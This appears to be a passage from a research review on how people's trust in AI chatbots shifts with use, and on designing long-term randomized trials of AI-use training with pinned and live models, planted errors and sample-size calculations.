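The rule treats all failures alike, but according to *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people learn most from an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy and its successes on tasks that humans find hard. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may therefore lose more trust than one that makes a mistake in tax law, even if the tax error matters more to the user. The rule could capture this only if b depended on the task.

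An ideal Bayesian learner would also react less to each new result as evidence accumulates. Someone who has seen 90 right answers in 100 and then sees a failure should lower her estimate of the model's accuracy only from about 90% to 89%, if the model has stayed the same. In the simple rule, a failure has the same proportional effect on the thousandth day as on the first. That is an overreaction if the model's version is fixed, but it can be sensible with a commercial chatbot that may have changed without notice.

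*Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI* (2026) presents the newest of these models, a computer simulation that leaves out changes in performance. It is based on "limits to success", a pattern in which growth reinforces itself until something limits it. In the simulation, good impressions of the AI lead to positive feelings and more use, which raise trust further. Later, the emotional effect wears off, users become more distant from the AI, and concerns about bias limit trust. Trust therefore rises, levels off, and may then decline.

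A rise followed by a plateau fits both models, because the simple rule produces the same path for anyone who starts with low trust. A rise followed by a long fall would distinguish them. If a, b, s and f stay fixed, average trust in the simple rule only moves towards its settling level, so a sustained fall after a rise would mean that something else had changed, such as users' enthusiasm or their ability to notice errors. The simulation shows that fading enthusiasm could produce such a fall, but not that it does so in real users.

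### What happens with repeated use

Kahr studied trust over several time scales. In two laboratory experiments, people made a series of legal decisions with advice from AI systems that differed in accuracy. A third experiment varied whether the AI's errors came early or late. In a fourth, participants planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed. Kahr also interviewed logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years.

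The AI's performance was a key influence on trust, but people did not always adapt well when it changed. Some first experiences anchored their behaviour, and they relied on the AI too much or too little for a time. They became more tolerant of the AI's errors as they became more familiar with it. In the simple rule, more tolerance means a smaller b. If b fell from 0.15 to 0.05, trust would settle at 0.90 instead of 0.75 with the same AI and noticed errors. Kahr notes that such a recovery of trust may not always be appropriate.

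The interviews add realism because these planners had used their tool for years in their own jobs. The interviews also revealed social and ethical considerations that a laboratory task may lack. But interviews rely on memory, and people who had stopped using such a tool might have described their trust changing differently.

In the essay-writing study, trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per exchange, while participants' confidence in completing the essay on their own fell by about the same amount. Participants averaged 4.7 exchanges, so the typical change was about half a point on the seven-point scale. These changes happened within one session, with a median writing time of 23 minutes, so they don't show what happens over weeks.

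Park and colleagues found that only 15.6% of participants raised their trust by 2 points or more, and that most of them had started with low trust. This is partly a result of the scale, because nobody who starts at 6 or 7 can rise by 2 points. Some of the 76.5% classed as stable may have started too high to show such an increase.

Participants who trusted the AI more also reported more confidence in themselves, and their confidence fell less. This suggests that people did not lose confidence in themselves because they came to trust the AI. It is also unclear in studies of this kind whether people lose confidence because they rely on AI or rely on AI because they lack confidence, as Du and Yu (2026) point out in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*. To separate these explanations, researchers have to follow changes within each person, because some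 people are always less confident than others.

The fall in self-confidence could increase reliance even if trust stays the same. In later work on the pasteurisation plant, Lee and Moray found that operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. By that account, a writer could rely more on a chatbot in June than in January just because she has become less confident in her own writing. Someone who measured only reliance might mistake this for a rise in trust.

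Several weeks of use can also make people fonder of an AI. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked one group to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about social and emotional matters for at least 10 minutes a day. The other group used technology as usual. Of the 149 people who completed the five weeks, 89 were in the first group and 60 in the second.

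Attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points more in the first group, perceived empathy by 26 and satisfaction by 11. General attitudes to AI did not differ significantly (a difference of 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 5.6). People may therefore grow attached to one chatbot without changing their opinion of AI as a whole. Chandra and colleagues did not separately measure trust in the accuracy of the chatbot's answers, which matters most for over-reliance.

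The size of these increases is hard to interpret because the researchers averaged each person's percentage change. If half of a group moved from a rating of 1 to 2 and the other half from 2 to 1, the average rating would stay the same, but the average percentage change would be +25%. Comparing two groups removes some of this distortion. But the first group began with lower satisfaction (3.41 out of 5, against 3.73), so part of its gain may have been catching up. Its members also rated the chatbot they had been using, while the others rated AI agents in general.

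Trust changed in different ways among participants in a four-week study of My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot. For *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) recruited 27 young adults in Sweden and Norway, 25 of whom completed all three surveys. Some found it more natural to ask the chatbot questions over time. Others became more critical after noticing inaccurate answers, commercial content or a lack of transparency. Because the answers were open-ended and the sample came from the researchers' own networks, the study gives reasons for changes in trust but can't be used to estimate how common those changes are.

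Longer surveys can follow more people but collect less information about what each of them experienced. IWM surveyed its American panel every two months from September 2024 to July 2025, according to its *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports 1,007 participants in the first wave and 434 in the sixth.

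WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarises results from what appears to be this panel. Over the ten months, participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or disclose information to it, especially for personally meaningful activities. Their willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. WRKdefined calls this calibration, meaning that people adjusted their reliance to what the AI could do. But a survey can show calibration only if researchers also know how well the AI performed each person's tasks. People may also keep a task for reasons other than the AI's ability, such as wanting to write their own birthday messages even if they think a chatbot would write them perfectly well.

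Another difficulty is that participants rated their favourite AI, so someone who switched chatbots between surveys could give a higher rating without trusting either one more than before. The panel also shows that a link between two attitudes doesn't necessarily explain how they change. Within single survey waves, *Tool or social actor?* (Klein and Utz, 2026) found that seeing AI as a social actor was linked to finding it credible, partly through enjoyment and perceived intelligence. It found no support for those indirect links in changes within the same person over time.

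### Why trust rises in some studies and falls in others

| Study | Length | People who completed it | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | One session | 302 | Trust rose, confidence in oneself fell |
| Landerberg and colleagues | 4 weeks | 25 | Trust moved in different directions |
| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | 149 | Attachment, perceived empathy and satisfaction rose |
| IWM | 10 months | 434 | Willingness to delegate fell, mostly for personal tasks |
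| Zhang | 18 months | 524 | Trust fell, then returned to slightly above its first level |

Trust tended to rise in the short studies and to fall or dip in the longer ones, but the length of the studies may not explain the difference. The studies also measured different things, and people did different things with the AI.

The task affects how many failures people notice. An essay or a conversation about stress has no correct answer to check against, so a fluent reply usually looks like a success. Under the simple rule, trust rises towards 1 when people notice no failures. People doing legal or logistics tasks have more chances to find out that the AI was wrong. Trust also depends on what people want from the AI. Landerberg and colleagues found that participants who used My AI as a search tool were often disappointed, while those who saw it as a social chatbot forgave its imprecision.

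People probably check an AI's answers more when the stakes are higher, and so notice more errors. Several My AI users followed its suggestions on everyday matters such as a pasta recipe, but many were reluctant to rely on it for scientific information. None of these studies randomised the stakes, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the stakes explain. They may also change what people mean by trust, since a user can think an AI is usually right and still refuse to let it make a decision she would have to answer for.

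An early error can matter for longer than a late one if first impressions anchor people's behaviour and familiarity later makes them more forgiving. The simple rule doesn't reproduce this. Suppose a person starts with trust of 0.5 and sees one failure in 20 answers. Her trust ends at 0.78 if the failure comes first, because 19 successes follow it, and at 0.69 if it comes last. A study that measures trust immediately after the final answer may therefore find that late errors reduce trust more, even if early ones have more influence on what people do in the following weeks.

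Changes in who answers a survey can also look like changes in trust. Suppose 1,000 people join a survey, and 600 rate their trust at 4 and 400 at 6, for an average of 4.8. If only 150 of the first group and 280 of the second remain at the end, average trust rises to 5.3 even though nobody has changed their mind. The true fall in willingness to delegate in the IWM panel could therefore be larger than reported if sceptics were more likely to leave, or smaller if enthusiasts were. The chatbots' performance may also have changed, since developers were releasing new versions of these commercial products during the long studies.

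### What training might do to the path

No study appears to have randomised AI-use training and then tracked trust for weeks or months. The Toronto trial of prompt writing and the trial with Chinese doctors both had follow-ups, but neither tracked trust. Chandra and colleagues told people what to use an AI for and gave them sample prompts, but did not teach them to check its output.

A survey of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh suggests that training could both raise and lower trust. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) found that frequent users rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5, against 2.85 for infrequent users. Students who said they understood how LLMs work rated it at 3.06, against 3.35 for the others. A course that explains LLMs and encourages people to use them might therefore lower trust at first and raise it later. But this was a single survey,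 and some students may have used ChatGPT more because they already trusted it.

The table below uses the simple rule to estimate how different lessons might affect trust over time. It assumes that the AI is right 90% of the time and that untrained users notice one error in three. Trust starts at 0.91, the level at which untrained users settle, except after a general warning, which immediately lowers it to 0.50. The last column gives average trust after 50 more answers, if people retain what they learned.

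| Lesson | Trust just after the lesson | Trust after 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| General warning about AI errors | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Practice that teaches people to notice every error | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| The same practice, with advice not to overreact to an error (b = 0.05) | 0.91 | 0.90 |

On the day of the course, only the warning appears to lower trust. After people have seen fifty answers, its effect has almost disappeared, because those who heard it still miss two in three errors and count them as correct answers. Learning to notice errors doesn't change trust immediately, but lowers it as people use the AI. This counts as trust drift because the model hasn't changed, but it happens because people see the AI's errors more clearly.

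In the last row, trust stays almost the same as with no lesson, but users notice every error instead of one in three. A researcher who tracked only trust would conclude that the lesson had failed, because the benefit would show only in users' reliance.

The table assumes that people keep using the AI equally often. Someone who takes a warning seriously may use it less and so see fewer of the successes that would restore their trust.

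## How to design a study that can tell these changes apart

Suppose a firm trains half its staff in January and finds in July that they handle AI output no better than the untrained half. The trained staff may have forgotten the course, their colleagues may have caught up, or the AI may have changed so much that the lessons no longer apply. A single test in July can't show which. To find out, researchers have to control who gets the training and which model people use, and take several measurements over the six months.

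### Lessons from trials of AI assistance

Researchers who compare people working with and without AI have already run into most of the practical problems. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of these researchers, who work in fields such as biosecurity, medicine and software engineering. Nearly all of the interviewees' trials tested access to AI rather than training in its use, but the same problems would arise in a trial of training.

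People differ in their skill with AI, and they improve over time. One interviewee expected a novice to gain little from an AI at first, and perhaps much more after six months of learning about it. If one group in a trial happens to contain more experienced users, researchers may mistake the effect of their experience for an effect of the treatment.

Another interviewee said that studies often confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they will use it after a few years of practice. Most trials measure current use, while people who assess the risks of a new model often want to know about later use. The effect of a course could differ greatly between the two, because practice alone may teach people to word requests but not to check sources.

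Even eight weeks may be too short for people to learn what an AI can do for them. METR describes a trial in which Active Site, a research organisation, randomly assigned 153 novices in a biology laboratory to use either an LLM or only the internet. It found that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the AI work out what had gone wrong in an experiment.

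Companies launched four leading models during those eight weeks. A model can also change while keeping its name. An interviewee who was planning a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that supposedly the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues point out that an update can distort the comparison between groups if only some participants receive it. If everyone receives it at once, the comparison can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system instead of a fixed one.

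Comparison groups are also hard to keep away from AI, because anyone can open a chatbot. In a trial of training, trained employees can show colleagues in the comparison group what they learned. Finally, results go out of date, because by the time researchers publish them, people have more practice and the models have changed.

Paskov and colleagues collected remedies for each problem. Researchers can measure people's AI skill beforehand and balance it across the groups. They can ask AI companies for access to a snapshot of the model that stays fixed for the whole study. They can lend the comparison group laptops that block AI tools, and at the end let participants admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Paskov and colleagues also suggest giving everyone an introductory lesson in AI, which makes sense when the study tests access to AI but would defeat the purpose of a study that tests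 training.

### Three training groups and two models

Researchers would first give everyone the same test and ask how much they had used AI. They would then sort people by skill and experience and randomise within each category, so that the study groups have similar shares of experts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this kind of balancing, especially in trials with fewer than 500 people.

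A third of the participants would then take the course, a third would take the course and a refresher three months later, and a third would take no AI course. Each third would be split in half by model, making six groups. One half would use a pinned model, which stays the same for six months, and the other would use the live model, which its developer keeps updating.

The invented scores below are averages out of 100 for work done with the AI. The live and pinned models are identical on the first day, so the same-day scores apply to both.

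| Training | Same day | Six months, pinned model | Six months, live model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 63 | 70 |
| Course | 72 | 67 | 71 |
| Course and refresher | 72 | 71 | 73 |

People who took the course led by 12 points on the first day. After six months with the live model, those who took it once led by only 1 point. The results from the pinned groups explain the 11-point drop.

| Change | Comparison | Result |
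|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Trained people on the pinned model: six months minus same day | 67 − 72 = −5 |
| Catching up | Untrained people on the pinned model: six months minus same day | 63 − 60 = +3 |
| Lessons made obsolete | Trained people's lead at six months: live model minus pinned model | 1 − 4 = −3 |

Forgetting accounts for 5 of the 11 points, and catching up and obsolete lessons account for 3 each. Someone who studied only trained users of the live model would have seen their score fall only from 72 to 71, because the better model made up for what they forgot, and would have concluded that they had lost almost nothing.

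The refresher raised scores on the pinned model by 4 points (71 against 67), so it recovered most of what people had forgotten. It added only 2 points on the live model. An employer would want to update the refresher's examples for the live model. But if a researcher updated them only for the half of participants using that model, the researcher couldn't tell whether a difference between the halves came from the model or the new examples.

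The table makes these comparisons look cleaner than they are. Trained people also learn from six months of use, so the 5-point fall is what they forgot minus what they picked up. If they picked up 3 points, as the untrained people did, they forgot 8. The 3 points for obsolete lessons may include lessons that are still correct but matter less because the new model makes fewer errors. Researchers can check by planting errors of both old and new kinds. If trained people catch more of the old kind than untrained people do, but no more of the new kind, they still remember the lesson but it doesn't help with the new model's errors.

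The pinned model also helps researchers interpret changes in trust. If people trust it more in June than in January, the change is trust drift, because the model has not changed. Any additional change among users of the live model is probably a response to the updates. Researchers can measure perception lag only with the live model, because the pinned model has no updates for users' perceptions to lag behind.

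Even if researchers use a single snapshot of a model, the hidden instructions, safety filters and tools around it can change. They have the most control if they run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on their own computers. In either case, they can ask the model the same few hundred questions every month and look for changes in its answers.

Keeping people on the pinned model may be harder. In METR's 2025 follow-up study of programmers, some left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. People give up much less by using a six-month-old model than by using no AI, but they may still turn to a newer one when the work matters. Researchers could require the pinned model for only a few hours of set tasks a week and accept that people will use other models the rest of the time. The pinned groups would then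 be partly exposed to the updates, making their effect look smaller than it is.

A cheaper design lets everyone use the live model at work but shows them output from both models at each test. Their answers to the pinned model's output show what they have forgotten or learned, and the difference between the two sets of answers shows whether the lessons fit the live model. This design can't isolate trust drift, because nobody uses an unchanging AI for the six months.

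### What to measure and when

Each test would have three parts, in which people judge AI output with some errors planted in it, complete tasks with the AI, and complete similar tasks alone.

| Measure | Start | Same day | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right output accepted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seeded errors accepted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assisted performance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
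| Unaided performance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted success of the model on each kind of task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated trust | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logged use | Previous two weeks | No | Since the course | Since the last test | Since the last test |
| Model's own score on the same items | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two acceptance rates show whether people have become better at telling right output from wrong or have only become more sceptical. If trained people's performance without the AI rises on the first day, the course has taught them the task as well as how to use AI. A fall in unaided performance months later would suggest that they are losing skill, especially if people who used the AI less have not declined. The one-month test can leave out this measure to save time, since skill is unlikely to change much in a few weeks. Clerc and colleagues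 also list performance without the AI among what future studies of their workshop should test.

Researchers also need to score the model on its own, to separate its improvement from people's and to check users' predictions. They should score its answers before planting any errors in them, and do so on the day of each test, because the live model may change before they analyse the results.

Tests at one, three and six months measure perception lag only roughly. If the developer releases an update in week 5 and users' predictions are accurate at three months, the lag could be anything up to eight weeks. Asking users two minutes of prediction questions every fortnight would narrow this down, but frequent questions tire people and may make them think about the AI more than usual. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, list balancing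 frequent check-ins against the burden on participants among the main difficulties of long studies. They also warn that initial excitement about a new tool distorts people's views before they settle, so a trial that gives people an unfamiliar AI should let them use it for a couple of weeks before the first test.

Every test needs new questions, because people may remember the old ones. Researchers can write five sets of questions and give them to different people in different orders, so that each set appears equally often at each test. A hard set then lowers the average score by the same amount at every test, so researchers won't mistake its difficulty for forgetting.

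### Tests that teach

Even with new items, taking a test can add to the training. Someone who spends half an hour looking for errors in AI output is practising what the course taught, even if nobody tells her the answers. She may also keep looking for errors afterwards because she expects another test.

Studies of training against misinformation suggest that testing people after training can greatly prolong its benefit. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* reports experiments in which people played either Tetris or a game that taught them how misinformation works. According to *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, the benefit of the training game wore off after two months, but it lasted three months when people took repeated tests in between. *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*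 (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) reports studies of a video and a game, with 503 and 673 people, in which the effects faded quickly without a test straight after the training.

The same-day test could therefore make a course look more durable than it would be in ordinary use. One way to avoid this is to test each person only once after the training. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) did this in an experiment on climate misinformation, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. People first read a short text that warned about a misleading petition and explained what was wrong with it. Each person then saw the petition once, either the same day, about 8 days later or about 29 days later, and estimated how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming.

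The effect of the text fell from d = 0.74 on the same day to 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29. Among people who read the text again after about 8 days, the effect on day 29 was 0.48. The second reading clearly improved their memory of the text, but they were not statistically significantly better at resisting the petition than people who read the text only once (d = 0.19). A trial would need about 420 people per group to detect a benefit of that size from a refresher.

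Testing everyone only once requires many more people, because researchers can't compare each person's score with an earlier one. As a compromise, they can give most participants every test and add a few groups who take only the first test, before the training, and the last one, six months later. If trained people do equally well on the last test whether or not they took the tests in between, they probably learned little from those tests. Researchers need to make the same comparison among untrained people, who may learn even more from the tests, making the course's benefit look smaller.

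### People who leave and lessons that spread

Maertens and colleagues expected to lose 30% of their participants. They lost 24% of those due to return after about 10 days and 48% of those due to return after about 30 days. A six-month study of volunteers recruited online could lose more. An employer's staff may be easier to keep in a study, since they can take the tests during working hours.

When people drop out, a study becomes less precise, and if they leave for reasons related to the training, its result may also be wrong. In the invented example with the pinned model, trained people scored 67 after six months and untrained people 63. These could be the averages of only those who stayed, after 30% of the trained group left because they found the course useless. If those who left would have scored 57, the average for the whole trained group would be 64, and its lead would be 1 point instead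 of 4. Researchers can't know the missing scores, but they can report how far below the observed scores they would have to be to change the conclusion.

People who stay in the study but skip the course raise a similar problem, because they are probably busier or less interested than those who attend. Leaving them out or counting them as untrained could therefore bias the results. The standard solution, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adopts, is to analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. This gives the effect of offering the course, which is what an employer needs to know. A separate calculation can estimate the effect on people who took it.

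When trained people pass on what they learned to untrained colleagues, the course looks less effective than it is. If one untrained person in five learns everything in the course this way, a true effect of d = 0.4 is measured as 0.32, and detecting it takes about 153 people per group instead of 98. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole teams, but members of a team tend to resemble one another, so each additional member provides less new information. With teams of ten and a modest correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the study needs about 142 people per group. That is slightly fewer than 153, and sharing within teams no longer lowers the estimate.

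### Training people in stages

Employers often can't train everyone at once. If they choose at random who goes first, those still waiting serve as a comparison group. Paskov and colleagues report one interviewee's view that researchers underuse such staggered roll-outs, which cost little because companies often introduce new tools in stages anyway.

Staggered training also lets researchers study forgetting without a pinned model. Suppose a firm trains one group in January, another in April and another in July, and tests them all in the last week of July. Everyone uses the same live model that week, so if the January group does worse than the July group, a change in the model can't be the reason. Testing a fourth group, which won't be trained until autumn, shows how well untrained people are doing by July.

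This works only if all the groups get the same course. If the trainer updates the examples between January and July, the July group may do better because it had a better lesson. The July group will also have used AI for six months before the course, so it may learn more or less from the course than beginners would. Testing each group on the day of its course would help show whether later groups start from a different level.

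Researchers who want results after six months must also leave some people untrained for that long. Many employers will be tempted to train them early, particularly if the first results look good, so researchers need managers to agree to the schedule in advance.

### Planting errors in real work

Planting errors in AI output is a good way to test whether people check it, but at work an uncaught error can reach a patient or a customer. In medicine, researchers should use simulated cases. In less dangerous work, they can plant errors in copies of old documents, or in drafts that a second person corrects before anyone uses them.

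An employee who knows which report contains a planted error will check it more carefully than usual, but hiding the errors completely would deceive her. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for ethics board approval whenever a trial involves deception, and for an explanation to participants afterwards. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone at the start that some AI output over the next six months will contain planted errors, without saying when. This warning will probably make people in every group more careful, so the comparison between groups should remain fair.

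Staff also need to know that their employer will not see their individual results. Otherwise an employee who missed seven of ten planted errors could reasonably worry about her job, and might refuse to take part or ask a colleague for help. People may also change their minds about sharing their chats. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants revise their permission during the study instead of signing one form at the start.

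Instead of planting errors, researchers could have experts look for the AI's real mistakes in a sample of finished work. This is more realistic but much slower. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, an expert would have to check about 200 pieces of output per participant to find ten errors. If an update cut the error rate to 1%, the expert would have to check about 1,000.

The comparison group deserves something for waiting, most obviously the course itself after the last test. Researchers should also check every group for harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists over-reliance, complacency and loss of skill among the harms that a trial should define beforehand and measure the same way for everyone.

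### How many people the study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about:

n = 15.7 / d²

Dividing 15.7 by d² gives a more exact group size than dividing 16 by d². The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting the effect. An effect of 0.4 requires 15.7 / 0.4², or about 98 people per group.

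It takes many more people to find out whether that effect has halved by six months. The change to detect is only 0.2, and each person now contributes two scores, both with random error. If r is the correlation between a person's two scores and D is the change in the lead, measured in standard deviations, then:

n = 15.7 × 2(1 − r) / D²

With a correlation of 0.6, this gives 15.7 × 0.8 / 0.04, or about 314 people per group. If 30% drop out, the researchers must recruit 314 / 0.7, or about 449 per group. With a correlation of 0.3, the study would need about 549 people per group even if nobody dropped out. Short tests lower the correlation because they contain more random error, so adding a few questions can greatly reduce the number of people needed.

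Assuming that the effect halves is cautious, because some measured effects have fallen further. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* gives three examples from training against misinformation, in which effects fell from d = 0.95 to 0.28 within a week, from 0.20 to 0.08, and from 0.13 to 0.05. The Toronto students also kept less than half of their lead after six weeks. If only 38% of an effect of 0.4 remained, about 200 people per group would be enough to detect the fall, before allowing for dropout.

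The numbers in the table grow as the questions get harder. The last column uses the much stricter threshold of 0.5% that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims.

| Question | People per group, 5% threshold | People per group, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an effect of 0.4 on the first day? | 98 | 166 |
| Has it halved after six months? | 314 | 532 |
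| The same, if 30% drop out | 449 | 761 |
| The same, if 48% drop out | 604 | 1,024 |
| Is the remaining effect of 0.2 greater than zero? | 392 | 666 |
| Did updates reduce the lead by 0.2? | 785 | 1,331 |

A study with 314 people per group at the end could therefore show that an effect had shrunk but fail to show that any of it remained. Adjusting for scores on the first test would solve this. If those scores also have a correlation of 0.6 with scores on the last test, the number of people needed per group to detect the remaining effect falls from 392 to about 251.

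The comparison in the last row needs the most people because it compares the trained people's lead on the live model with their lead on the pinned one. Each of the four groups needs 785 people, or 3,140 in all, which is 16 times the 196 needed to detect the original effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that comparing two differences takes about four times as many people, but that holds only if the difference between the leads is as large as the original effect. Here it is half as large, which multiplies the number by four again.

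Showing each participant output from both models would bring the required sample back to about 314 people per group, if their scores on the two models also correlate at 0.6. This reduction is the strongest argument for the cheaper design. A study could then keep a smaller group on the pinned model throughout to look for changes in trust over time.

The groups that skip the intermediate tests must also be large. With 314 regularly tested people for comparison, 98 people who take only the first and last tests would be enough to detect a teaching effect of about 0.32. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 520 such people.

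Existing trials are much smaller than this. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial that splits 110 people into two equal groups can reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, and it can't reliably detect any realistic amount of fading. The trial with Active Site cost $1.9 million, but METR considers skilled staff the main constraint, since four people spent more than a year on the trial.

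### Where the published guidance conflicts

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is the most complete guide to running randomized trials of AI, although nobody has yet shown that following it improves research. Most of its advice also applies to a trial of training, but its rule against combining access to AI with extra training has to change. The rule is there because researchers who combine the two can't tell which one helped. In a trial of training, the course is the treatment, so everyone must have the same access to AI.

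*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reports on whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. In an appendix on trials with human participants, McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both the group with AI and the group without it. They note that a lesson in using AI may also teach some biology, so if only the group with AI takes it, that group may do better because of the biology.

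A trial of training can't give everyone the course, but it can follow the reasoning behind this advice by giving both groups the same instruction in the subject and in operating the tool. The trained group would then learn to check the AI's output, while the comparison group would spend the same time on something unrelated. Any difference between the groups should come from the lesson on checking rather than from extra attention or better knowledge of the subject. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes comparing practice in resisting AI errors with a purely factual lesson and with no lesson, because practice might be no better than a cheap leaflet. An employer deciding whether to offer any course would still want the comparison with no lesson.

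The guidance also differs on how closely to watch people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests using browser extensions, activity logs and screen recordings to check that people keep to their assigned condition. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who know they are being recorded may use a chatbot differently. In a study of checking, this could hide a decline in checking, because an employee who feels watched may keep opening sources she would otherwise ignore. A reasonable compromise would be to log when people use the AI without recording their screens. At the end, researchers could offer an amnesty to people who report use that the log missed.

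Mitchell and colleagues describe three ways of gathering long-term data. Controlled trials can show what caused a change, but they usually last only weeks and lose participants. Field studies, which follow people's ordinary use of AI, are more realistic and can cover far more people, but other events may explain what they find, and AI companies own most of the records. In simulations, an LLM plays the user. These are cheap and put nobody at risk, but the simulated people become less realistic over longer simulated periods. Simulations could therefore help find faults in a test before real people take it, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggests, but they are poorly suited to measuring how much people forget in six months.

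The sharpest conflict is between keeping the model fixed and keeping the study realistic. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* favours pinning the model to one version because an update during the study can make it unclear what caused a result. But employees have to cope with updates at work, and a pinned model may be out of date before the trial ends. METR's answer is to run new trials about every six months, or a continuous one that recruits new people as new models appear. That would keep the results current, but researchers would also need to bring back earlier participants to measure what they have forgotten.

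A team that can test only one model should choose it based on the research question. To learn how quickly people forget a course, it should use the pinned model, since updates would make forgetting harder to measure. An employer who wants to know whether last January's course still helps should use the live model, with a comparison group and a record of the model's own scores. The employer would not learn exactly why the trained group's lead had shrunk, but would know whether to run the course again.
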